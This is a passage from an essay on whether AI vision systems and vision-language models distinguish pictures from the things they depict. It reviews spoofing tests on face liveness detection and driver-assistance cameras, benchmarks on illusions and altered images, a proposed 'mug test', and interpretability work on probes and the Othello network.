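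More recent tests have also found large differences between products. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* describes a 2025 test of six active and 12 passive detectors for the US Department of Homeland Security. Three active detectors but only one passive detector stayed within the limit for missed attacks. The passive one, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and turned away fewer than 0.5% of real people. One active detector missed no attacks but turned away about 6% of real people. These figures can't be compared directly with NIST's results for photographs, because the test also included other types of attack. Biometric Update also reports that in an earlier round of government tests, one system missed 88% of printouts and screens, although the median was only 2%.

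### Projected pedestrians and pictured signs

Driver-assistance systems use cameras to detect pedestrians, vehicles and road signs, then warn the driver or, in some cases, brake or steer. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues found that two commercial systems, the Tesla Model X's and the Mobileye 630, treated images without depth as real objects. Security Affairs, a security news site, reports that the Tesla took a projected figure for a real person and the Mobileye took a projected road sign for a real one. In a trial on a closed road, a Tesla slowed from 18 to 14 miles per hour as it approached a projected pedestrian. Another Tesla stopped for a stop sign that appeared briefly in an advertisement on a screen. These results are several years old and don't show how current cars would respond.

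Such mistakes can happen even when no one is trying to fool the system. Faster R-CNN, an object detector widely used by researchers, marked people in photographs on advertisements as pedestrians.

One likely cause is that engineers trained these detectors on labelled images of real objects, with no projections labelled as projections. As with the dog unit trained only on photographs, the content of a detector's state may therefore be "pedestrian or picture of one". If so, the detector was right about the projection. The car as a whole still made a mistake, because its function was to avoid people and obstacles, and the projection was neither.

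One possible fix is to check for depth. Radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) can help establish whether there is a solid body where the camera detects a person. But the Tesla that slowed for the projected pedestrian already had radar and ultrasonic sensors. A system may prioritize the camera because failing to stop for a real pedestrian is much worse than braking for nothing. A cautious human driver might also slow down for a strange figure on the road without being convinced it was a person.

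A camera on a moving car can also provide evidence of depth. A pedestrian standing in front of a wall shifts across the view faster than the wall does, while a pedestrian painted on the wall shifts along with it. Ngan and colleagues found that many face detectors also made fewer errors with video than with a single still, though some did not improve.

Nassi and colleagues proposed a checker that uses four small networks to tell real road signs from false ones. The first checks whether a sign fits its surroundings. The second examines the sign's surface, where bricks or leaves may show through a projection. The third examines its brightness, and the fourth uses the apparent motion between video frames to estimate depth. A fifth network combines their results. On recorded images, the checker caught 99.4% of the false signs without rejecting any real ones, while a single network trained for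 the same task caught 97.6%. But the false signs were projected onto only nine surfaces, so the result doesn't establish how well the checker would work on other roads.

Depth can't always distinguish a picture from the real thing, because a real stop sign is flat too. A stop sign on a pole and one in an advertisement may look identical. They differ because a road authority put the one on the pole there to instruct drivers. The surroundings are usually a good clue to this, just as a frame and a gallery wall suggest that somebody meant a canvas to be seen as a picture. The checker can use the surroundings without any information about who puts up road signs or why.

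### Rejecting a picture without understanding it

A face recognition system with a good liveness detector passes the telling-apart test because it treats a face and a photograph of the face differently, even when it receives only one. Unlike Watanabe's pigeons, it can also make two distinctions at once, sorting faces by identity and by whether they are live.

Once the system has identified the photograph, it just rejects it, which doesn't require treating the photograph as a picture of anyone. A drinks machine can likewise tell plastic tokens from coins and reject the tokens without treating them as pictures of coins.

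To represent a photograph as an image of Anna, the system would need information about where the photograph came from, and a use for that information. A short program could combine the recogniser's output "Anna" and the detector's output "photograph" into the message "photograph of Anna", but nothing in the two outputs connects the photograph with the person who stood in front of the camera. If that person was Anna's identical twin, Beth, the recogniser might still output "Anna", because it compares faces, and the message would be wrong.

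The same software does use one picture, the photograph on the identity document. On Briscoe's account, this photograph plausibly represents the customer, because its job is to guide whom the bank accepts, and if it had shown a different face, the bank would have accepted a different person. But the engineers gave it that job when they decided which input would come from the document. Since the usual similarity score is symmetric, the direction of representation comes from how people set up and use the comparison.

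The comparison doesn't allow for the picture being wrong either. If the score is too low, the software rejects the customer, whereas a bank clerk could conclude that she is who she says she is and that the photograph is a poor likeness. Software can detect some faults in photographs, such as the closed eyes and blur mentioned in NIST's announcement of its evaluations. But a program can detect blur without any information about the person photographed. To find that a photograph makes Anna's nose too long, it would have to compare the photograph with Anna and attribute the difference to the photograph.

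A driver who dismissed every picture would sometimes make a mistake. A drawing of a deer on a warning sign means that real deer may be on the road ahead. A driver who understands the sign watches for them, but doesn't brake as if the drawn deer were about to jump out. If the herd has moved away, she may decide that the sign is out of date. A driving system could learn to slow down at this sign as it learns to stop at a red octagon, without treating the drawing as a picture of a deer. The correct response to a pictorial sign is therefore weak evidence that a system understands it as a picture.

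A failure is more informative. If a car brakes for a projected pedestrian as it would for a real one, either it did not distinguish the two or the distinction did not control the brakes. As with the baboons, both explanations remain possible, since the car's other sensors may have registered that nothing solid was there.

If the car no longer brakes for projections after an update, it now responds to some difference between projections and pedestrians, at least under the test conditions. The difference might be brightness, depth or an unlikely position on the road, and the car could use any of these without treating the projection as a picture of a pedestrian. Engineers also have little reason to aim for more, since a car that safely ignores projected pedestrians has done its job. A better test would use systems that must answer questions about what pictures show, such as models that process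 both images and language.

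## Tests of what vision-language models make of pictures

A vision-language model takes in images and text and answers in text, so researchers can question it about pictures much as they question children. Children and baboons can come across both a banana and a photograph of one, so researchers can test whether they treat the two differently. A vision-language model receives all its visual input as image files, so it isn't obvious what could count as the real banana in such a test.

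### The thing itself

One answer is that we should ask about the pictures in the scene, and treat the image file like the image on a person's retina. If a mug stands on a table next to a printed photograph of it, the print is the picture and the mug is the thing pictured, even though the model receives both through the same file.

This works only if the file contains some trace of the print's surface. If the print filled the whole frame, the file could be almost identical to one from a camera pointed at the mug. In *When Depth Lies*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested models on scenes with mirrors and left out images in which a reflection filled the view, because people can't tell those from direct views either. A model that failed on such an image might do so only because the image didn't contain enough information.

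We can also treat the whole file as a picture of something the model has other information about. Suppose a user uploads a photograph in which her dog looks green, and writes that the dog is brown. The model can't take a second look at the dog, as we could, but the text can partly substitute for one. The model could compare the photograph with the text and attribute the green to the camera.

Vision-language-action models control robots by taking in images and an instruction and outputting movements. *PointVLA* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced some laundry detergent with a photograph of it on a screen. Two models that relied on flat camera images, OpenVLA and DexVLA, tried to grasp the photographed detergent. DexVLA tried repeatedly, rather like Garner's monkey with the flowers on her cup. The PointVLA model, which also receives three-dimensional measurements, did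 not reach for it, because the measurements showed that the space was empty.

A robot can pick up detergent but not a photograph of detergent, and this difference doesn't depend on what anyone writes about them. But the difference helps only if training uses it, and DexVLA's repeated failures evidently didn't change what it did next. PointVLA did better by detecting that the detergent was missing, in the same way as a car that checks for depth. It didn't need to detect that a photograph was present or what the photograph showed.

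A model trained on captioned images has had more opportunity than the robot to learn what pictures depict, because many captions distinguish a dog from a poster of a dog, and some name the particular dog. But the model has never picked anything up, so it has had less opportunity to learn that a picture is not the thing it depicts.

### Mirrors and look-alikes

Although a reflection isn't a picture that anybody made, it raises two of the same problems. The viewer has to tell a reflected chair from the real one and connect the two. Yin and colleagues collected 1,011 images of scenes with mirrors, windows, water and other reflective surfaces. They tested models on whether a marked object was visible directly, only in a reflection, or both ways, and on which real object matched a given reflection. They also gave the models a depth map of each scene and an outline of the reflective surface, so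 the models didn't have to find the surface themselves.

| Task | Guessing | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | People, with depth maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen directly, reflected or both (three linked questions, all correct) | 12.3% | 30.5% | 37.4% | 92.3% |
| Matching reflections with objects | 15.0% | 42.7% | 48.4% | 90.5% |
| All eight tasks | 14.1% | 32.3% | 40.1% | 90.7% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best overall score of the ten models, but it was still much closer to guessing than to human performance. Depth data, which helped the PointVLA robot, can lower accuracy when there are mirrors. A depth sensor measures the whole path of the light, to the mirror and on to the chair, so it places the reflected chair behind the mirror. When Yin and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, depth maps along with the images, its accuracy at judging collision risk fell from 52.6% to 36.0%.

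Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, tested whether CLIP, an older network trained on captioned images, can distinguish real objects from look-alikes. CLIP encodes images and text as embeddings that can be compared. The researchers collected about 500 images of real things, such as cats and bikes, and 700 of look-alikes, including toys, statues, drawings and chance likenesses. They compared each image's embedding with those of two descriptions, for example "A photo of a real cat" and "An image of an object that looks like a cat", and took the more similar description as CLIP's answer.

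The best pair of descriptions gave 81% correct answers. The worst gave 58%, about what a system would score by always answering "look-alike". The researchers then calculated the average difference between the embeddings of look-alikes and those of real objects. Using only this difference, calculated for each kind of object from the other 15 kinds, they sorted 88% of the images correctly. CLIP's embeddings therefore encode something that look-alike cats and look-alike bikes have in common. But these figures pool drawings with accidental resemblances, so they don't show whether CLIP separates a drawing of a cat from a cloud that happens to look like a cat.

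Newer models still make mistakes about look-alikes. Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, collected 650 real photographs that people tend to misread at first glance. For photographs in which one thing reminds people of another, GPT-5.5 answered 69.0% of questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.9%, compared with averages of 59.2% and 61.4% over all the photographs.

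There doesn't appear to be a dedicated test of whether current models distinguish the objects in a room from the objects shown on a poster or television screen there. Such a test would need careful scoring, because a program that searches answers for the word "cat" would count "a picture of a cat" as a mistake, even though the phrase doesn't mean that there is a cat in the room. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026) deals with this by putting mentions of depicted things in a separate category from claims that something is present.

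### Pictures that resemble famous illusions

Other tests check whether a model responds to the picture it was given or to a well-known picture that resembles it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) drew a version in which one line really was much longer. He also removed the illusion from nine other pictures, for example by replacing the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit with an ordinary duck. He drew a simple control picture for almost every illusion.

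Ullman showed the pictures to eight models and scored whether each answer was one that a person might give. The three leading models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, recognised the real illusions but also treated most of the imitations as illusions. This rose to nearly all of the imitations when Ullman began his questions with "In the following visual illusion". The models also reported illusions in some of the control pictures.

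The models had answered as if the drawing in front of them were the famous one. Ullman thinks they probably matched it to similar pictures from their training. This sensitivity to similarity led them to the wrong picture. Wang and Wang (2026) describe the same tendency in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*. They gave a model tools for drawing lines on an image, cropping it and comparing parts side by side, so it could check the lines instead of relying on the familiar look of the figure.

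In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Eiji Watanabe (2026; not the Watanabe who trained the pigeons) ran a much larger test on two current models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. He drew 300 new images of 25 illusions, reversing the parts that cause the illusion in some and removing them in others. He then asked the models either how the figure looked or what was physically the case.

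When Watanabe asked about the physical facts, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. When he asked how the figure looked, illusory answers were common again, even after he had told the models the facts. Sonnet usually gave the opposite answer when he reversed the arrowheads or their equivalents, so it wasn't just repeating a memorised answer. But for five figures the models gave the illusory answer to the control images too. One was the Kanizsa triangle, in which notched discs suggest a triangle that isn't drawn. When Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the impression for people, the models still reported a triangle at least 90% of the time.

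Distinguishing how something looks from how it is seems close to accepting that a picture may be wrong. But Watanabe's two questions were about the same lines, which weren't a picture of anything. He also acknowledges that the models may only have learned how people describe these figures.

### Familiar things with a changed detail

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested five models on pictures that conflicted with what the models had learned, such as a puma with five legs and altered logos, flags and game boards. The models had first scored 100% on identifying and counting the parts of the original versions. On the altered pictures they averaged 17.05%, and about three-quarters of all their answers would have been right for the original. On altered animals they averaged about 2%. GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out later, did similarly badly.

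Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to 554 pairs of pictures and 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, in *CounterCount*. They mostly used pictures with small numbers of things to count, such as a rabbit with four ears, so that the models would be less likely to fail just from counting badly. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports a similar comparison for GPT-5.

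| Source | Who answered | Original pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | Five models, average | 100% | 17.05% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There* | GPT-5, counting | 93.2% | 15.1% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | 16 models, average | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | People | 98.9% | 97.5% |

The higher scores in Alzahrani and colleagues' test may reflect easier pictures as well as better models, so the table doesn't show how fast models are improving. Neither they nor Yin and colleagues tested the developers' largest current models. The effect also varies with the subject. On pictures from industry, GPT-5 scored higher on the altered versions (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%).

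These mistakes resemble those of the three-year-olds who, when asked about Zaitchik's photograph of a duck, said where the duck was now. When asked how many legs the puma in the picture had, the models gave the number that pumas normally have. In both cases, information about the subject seems to have replaced the content of the picture.

The question "How many legs does this animal have?" could be about the animal and not the picture, so someone who took the fifth leg for a mistake in the picture might sensibly answer "four". Alzahrani and colleagues removed most of this ambiguity by also telling the models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. The average on altered pictures rose by only 4.3 percentage points.

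Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model recognizes that a picture can misrepresent its subject. The model could count five legs in a picture of a puma without representing whether any real puma has five. To test for this, experimenters would have to ask both what the picture shows and what the animal was really like, using cases where the correct answers differ.

### A proposal: the mug and its photograph

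The following test is a proposal, and it has no results yet. Someone photographs a mug full of coffee, drinks the coffee, and puts the empty mug next to the printed photograph. The model receives an image of the two side by side. A note explains that one object is a photograph of the other, without saying which, and gives some information about the mug's past colour. The experimenter then asks four yes-or-no questions:

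- **Telling apart:** "Could anyone pour coffee out of either object?" The answer is no. In half the scenes the mug is full and the photograph shows it empty, so the answer is yes.
- **Transfer:** "Is there a raised star on the back of the mug?" The back of the mug faces away from the camera, but the photograph shows it, with or without a star.
- **Direction:** "If the object on the left had always had a red stripe, would the object on the right show one too?" The answer is yes if the mug is on the left, and no if the photograph is.
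- **Picture may be wrong:** "Did the photograph get the mug's colour wrong?" The mug is now blue. The note says either that it has always been blue or that it was green until its owner painted it last week, after taking the photograph. A green photograph is wrong in the first case but only out of date in the second. A blue photograph is right in the first case and wrong in the second.

The coffee example doesn't work for the last question, because once someone empties the mug, a photograph of it full is merely out of date, like Zaitchik's photographs.

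If every combination of these features appears equally often, different ways of responding to pictures produce different scores. A system that treated the mug and the photograph as two similar objects would give the same answer about the stripe whichever side the mug was on, so it would be right half the time. It would also call the photograph wrong whenever the colours differed, and would again be right half the time.

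| Response | Telling apart | Transfer | Direction | Picture may be wrong | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Independence | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Confusion | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Twins | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Equivalence, in the full sense | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Real models make occasional mistakes. If a model answers each question correctly in 90% of scenes and its mistakes are independent, it gets all four right in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66% of scenes. The figure is 90% if its mistakes always fall in the same scenes, and 60% if no two fall in the same scene. All three figures are well above the 25% for twins. Experimenters should still report each question separately, because a low combined score could come from one difficult question.

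The mug test would need several controls, including asking the same questions without the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) studies models that answer as if they could see an image when there is none. A model without the image should do no better than guessing. If it does better, the notes must contain clues to the answers. Some scenes should also contain only the photograph, since the baboons made mistakes when they had no real banana for comparison.

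Experimenters would also have to vary the paper, lighting and borders of the photographs, so that the model can't rely on one telltale sign. *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this problem with a sealed box. Someone can tell whether the box contains water or ice by feeling how cold it is, but has to open it to find out whether a coin inside shows heads or tails. In the paper's experiment, image classifiers had to tell a closed square from one with a single wrong pixel, when the squares were hidden among random black and white dots. Accuracy fell to about 50% once the images were large enough. A person might also struggle to find one wrong pixel among thousands, so this result is little evidence about whether models understand pictures, but the warning about easy signs applies to the mug.

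### Success learned from captions

A model might pass the mug test because its training text contains a great deal about photographs, including many captions and presumably remarks about faded prints and faulty printers. One could object that such a model has learned only what people say about photographs.

People also learn much of this from others, like the visitor who read the label next to Johns's target. If a model can apply what it has read to new scenes, the fact that it learned from captions isn't a good reason to deny that it takes the photograph as a photograph. Someone who thinks content requires direct contact with things will disagree, but that objection applies to everything the model represents, not just pictures.

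Learning from captions matters if it lets a model answer without using the picture. In a preliminary check, Watanabe found that summaries of the models' reasoning contained the illusion's name and typical answer before the models gave their own answers. Answering without the picture is harder in the mug test, because no caption records which side the mug is on in a new scene. Finding out whether a model that passes tracks the photograph and the mug separately requires looking at its internal activity.

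A stricter version would use a kind of picture that no caption describes. The note could say that the photograph came from a new printer that swaps blue and orange. An orange photograph of a blue mug would then be correct, but a model that went by matching colours, or by what people usually say about photographs, would judge a blue one correct instead. Maps often work similarly, since a reader who knows the key doesn't expect a road to be red because the map shows it in red.

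### Image generators

An image generator produces a picture from a written request. Jonas held that making an image requires the ability to perceive something as an image. So if generators make images in his sense, they must also be able to perceive things as images.

Generated pictures have most of the properties that Jonas attributed to images. But it is doubtful whether the generator counts as their maker, because he required the maker to intend the likeness and to be free to vary a thing's form in imagination.

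There is a little evidence that image generators can depart from the usual look of a thing on request, though perhaps not reliably. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. Alzahrani and colleagues used a later Google generator, Nano Banana, to make pictures of altered familiar things, such as a giraffe with five heads and a car with six wheels. They checked every picture and had the generator redo the failures, so their finished collection doesn't show how often it succeeded on the first try.

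Intention is the harder requirement. The person who asks for a giraffe with five heads intends the picture to look like one, and it is natural to say she made the picture with the generator's help. Working on request doesn't rule out the generator having its own intention, because illustrators work on request too. But an illustrator who notices that she has drawn four rings instead of the five her client asked for will treat her drawing as a mistake and correct it, whereas it was people who noticed Nano Banana's mistakes.

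Vo and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on Jonas's claim that making images presupposes perceiving them. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to add extra legs to pictures of animals, then asked several models to count the legs. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every count wrong. However, the generator and the viewer were different models, and people had discarded the bad pictures, so no single system was shown to draw legs it couldn't count. If the researchers were the makers, because the intention was theirs, then the makers could count the legs, and producing pictures on request doesn't meet Jonas's criterion. A stronger candidate would be a system that compared its own drawing with the request, found the missing ring and added it without being prompted.

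## Evidence from inside neural networks

Researchers have to look inside a model that passes the mug test to find out whether it keeps separate records of the mug and its photograph. This is much easier than looking inside a pigeon, because they can record the activity of every unit, change some of it, and run the same input again to see what happens. The drug that silenced part of the hippocampus in the mice was a crude version of the same method.

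### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's internal activity. Suppose we want to know whether a vision-language model encodes which of two objects on a table is a photograph. We show it 2,000 scenes, half of them with the photograph on the left, and record one layer's activity for each scene as a list of numbers. We label each list "left" or "right", train the probe on 1,600 of the lists, and test it on the other 400. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "left" if the total exceeds a threshold. A nonlinear probe has extra units between its input and output, so it can also respond to combinations of numbers.

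Suppose the probe gets 380 of the 400 right (the figures are invented). The layer's activity then correlates with the photograph's position, but the rest of the model may not use this correlation.

To test whether the model uses the activity the probe reads, we change the layer's activity so that the probe's output switches between "left" and "right". We then let the later layers run as usual and ask the model which object could hold coffee. If its answer stays the same in all 400 scenes, the activity we changed makes no difference to that answer. If the answers switch sides, and random changes of the same size don't have this effect, the model uses that activity to answer.

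Even if no answer changes, the model might be using a second copy of the information that the edit missed. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns that deleting a single direction in a network's activity, meaning one weighted sum of the numbers that make up that activity, doesn't test whether the network needs the information, because a new probe may still find it afterwards.

### When the probe does the work

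A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, recorded the activity of ELMo, an early language network, for each word in a large set of sentences. They trained probes to identify the word's part of speech from 45 options. They then gave the probes a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so Hewitt and Liang reasoned that a probe could reproduce them only by memorising each word's tag.

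| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on real part-of-speech tags minus its accuracy on meaningless ones. The larger nonlinear probe did almost as well with meaningless tags as with real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. The linear probe was nearly as accurate on the real tags but much worse at memorising the meaningless ones, so its score is better evidence.

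*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble real ones. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same random tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that did well on random tags (74.48%) although other tests suggested that it learned very little by itself. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a network's activity contains nothing that could help with random tags. If a network clearly encodes which word it is processing, a probe can easily look up even an arbitrary tag. Low selectivity is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that a probe's accuracy comes entirely from its own learning.

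Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents them as a baseline for probes. In *Refit the Probe*, for example, probes with shuffled labels stayed at about 50% accuracy on a task with two possible answers, while probes with the correct labels reached almost 100%.

### Harding's three criteria

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding combined probes and interventions into a general test for representation. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), she proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity in a network represents a property of its inputs:

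- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activity could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for some input.

A successful probe satisfies the first criterion. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that this is close to what informational theories of content require.

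To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers remove it and check whether the output gets worse in the way they would expect. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If we remove the information that the subject is singular, both probabilities should move towards 50%. If the model instead switches to "was", this doesn't show that it was using the information about number. The edit should also leave other information alone, because an edit that scrambled the model's analysis of the whole sentence might produce the same 50%. Harding suggests training further probes to check for such side effects, but accepts that nobody can check every property.

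The test for misrepresentation goes in the opposite direction. Harding imagines a model that wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that some internal state represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing that state to represent the word as a noun should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

We need the third criterion because a state that couldn't be wrong wouldn't be a representation in our sense. Harding's test at least gives researchers a way to find out which mistakes come from which states. *Representation in large language models* (2025) nevertheless leaves the criterion out, partly on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for its own purposes.

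A model can meet this criterion without passing our test about error. It might represent a photograph of a mug as a mug, and correcting that state might improve its answers. The model would then have misrepresented the photograph, as the baboons did when they ate one. To pass our test, it would have to represent the photograph as being wrong about the mug.

Harding also defines her criteria relative to a task that the researchers choose, to avoid settling whether a network's states have meaning apart from human interpretation. Someone who agrees with Searle could therefore accept that a network meets all three criteria and still deny that it has any original intentionality.

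### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

The best-known case of a probe followed by an intervention involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of one or more of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs are then flipped to the player's colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of the squares played doesn't directly show who holds which square.

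Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on 20 million lists of random legal moves in the board game Othello. The network received only the names of squares, such as "A4", without the rules or a picture of the board, and learned to predict the next one. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. It can't have done this by memorising games, because another copy, trained with all games starting with one of the four possible opening moves removed, predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

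Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares, while a nonlinear probe was wrong about only 1.7%. When they trained the nonlinear probe on a network with random settings, it got about a quarter of squares wrong.

They intervened by adjusting the network's activity until the probe read one disc as having the opposite colour. They had to repeat the adjustment in later layers, because the network tended to restore the original colour, presumably from the list of moves. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. Without the edit, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the same board. The method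 also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors after the edit and 2.59 without it. None of the network's training games contained such boards, so it can't have memorised which moves usually followed them.

A nonlinear probe might itself have computed the board from a record of the moves, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this worry in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that the network encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The same activity therefore represents a black disc on one turn and a white disc on the next, which is why linear probes for black and white had failed. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" correctly classified up to 99.6% of squares.

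This discovery also made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding one list of numbers to the network's activity, with an average of 0.10 errors. They could also remove a disc from the encoded board, with 0.02 errors.

It may be possible to predict some of what a probe finds without knowing which discs were flipped. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured how well a simple program could guess the board from only where and when each player had placed discs. A probe that scores lower than this program gives no evidence that the network has worked out anything more.

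| What the probe had to read | Floor, without flips | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 80% | 74.5% | 89.2% |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 81% | 98.6% | 98.5% |

The linear probe for black and white scores below the floor, but the one for "mine" and "theirs" covers about 92% of the distance between the floor and a perfect score, so the network's activity reflects the flips. Garg's method doesn't test whether the network uses this information, but its results and the edits together are strong evidence.

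The board state doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues expected the network to work out the board in its earlier layers and the legal moves in its later ones. From about the middle of the game, it often computed the legal moves before it had computed the whole board. They suggest that it may use a simpler method late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But editing the network's representation of the board still worked in these positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use both methods.

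Other work questions how coherent the encoded board is. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found it fragmented, and warns that probes can make such an internal model look sounder than it is. However, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that researchers have found linear encodings of the board even in single-layer networks, and stronger ones in deeper networks. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) extends the research from board positions to detecting rule violations.

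The Othello network clearly meets Harding's criterion of information, and the edits are good evidence of use. The predictions also changed as expected, to moves that fit the edited board. An edit that disturbed many other squares would have produced more errors. The edits also show that misrepresentation is possible in principle, because an edited state doesn't match the actual game and leads the network to predict illegal moves. But the researchers caused these errors, so a fuller test would start with the network's own mistakes. Li and colleagues trained another version on games by expert players, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. If probes showed that it encoded the wrong board in those cases, and correcting the board made the predictions legal, it would have misrepresented the game without the researchers' intervention.

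*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as ideally a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves the relations between things. Such a mapping is not enough for representation, but the edits add the kind of evidence that defenders of structural theories ask for. They show that the network itself uses the encoded board, and that its predictions get worse when this board fits the game less well.

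The board state still has little to do with pictures. When the encoded board disagreed with the list of moves, the network sometimes restored the board from the list. This can be called error correction even if the network doesn't represent the earlier state as a mistaken version of anything, just as a thermostat brings a room back to 20 degrees without representing the cold room as a bad copy of a warm one.

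### Units that respond to a photograph, a drawing and a name

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Gabriel Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a unit in CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, that responded to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him, and images of the written word "spider". These inputs look very different, so the unit can't have been responding to a shared colour or shape.

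This transfer goes well beyond what the pigeons did with silhouettes, but it makes the unit useless for telling a picture from a name. If the unit's activity is 0.9 for the photograph, the drawing and the word, a later layer can't recover from that value which of the three was present. The more evenly a unit responds to different ways of showing something, the less it helps distinguish them. All three inputs were also image files, so the unit shows transfer between pictures and words, not between a picture and the thing itself.

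Goh and colleagues found that CLIP could mistake a written name for the thing it names. When they stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, the network classified the apple as an iPod. Images of products often include the product's name, so printed words were probably a good guide to the captions in CLIP's training data. A person would also use the label as evidence, but conclude that it was wrong or a joke.

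CLIP couldn't give that answer because it can only choose from the descriptions it is given. The apple result therefore shows that the word influenced the output more than the fruit did, but it doesn't show that CLIP failed to encode the difference between them. Other units might encode the presence of a label or a sheet of paper. Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld found evidence of a similar encoding when they used a direction in CLIP's embeddings to sort look-alikes from real objects. But their experiment was in effect a probe, so it meets only the criterion of information.

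### How a question changes the encoding of a picture

Vision-language models can use a question to single out one thing in an image. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, studied how two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, do this. They put the question before the image so that it could affect how the models encoded the image.

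Most of the images Song and colleagues used contained three coloured shapes. They trained a linear probe to predict, from the model's activity for each shape, whether the question was about that shape. For "How many shapes are red?", for example, the probe should pick out the red heart but not the green triangle. Its accuracy was near chance (50%) in the early layers and rose in the middle ones. When they removed the question or replaced it with a description of the objects, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer. The probe was therefore detecting something that the question had added, not just the colours and shapes.

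They then tested whether the models used this mark. They ran the same image with two questions, one about a given object and one about something else, and subtracted the model's activity for that object under the second question from its activity under the first. Averaging these differences over many images gave them a direction that they could add to the activity for any object. When they added it to a blue cross in an image with one green shape and asked how many green shapes there were, the model answered "2".

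Such edits changed the answer as intended in about 60% of cases for counting questions and in nearly all cases for yes-or-no and position questions. Random changes of the same size did worse. A direction derived from one kind of question usually worked for the others, but the one from position questions worked poorly for counting. Directions derived from the simple shapes also worked on photographs of everyday scenes.

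Song and colleagues' results meet the criteria of information and use about as well as those from the Othello network. They also found that when they told a model to focus on shape, it encoded the shapes more strongly relative to the colours, and that removing this kind of emphasis made the model less confident in its answers.

The mark shows which object a question is about, so it links words to part of an image rather than linking two things in the image. In a scene with a mug and a photograph of it, the mark should fall on whichever one we ask about. It would do the same with two mugs. The experiment did not require the models to distinguish a picture from a thing, because every object was equally real or equally drawn.

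### Information that a model doesn't use

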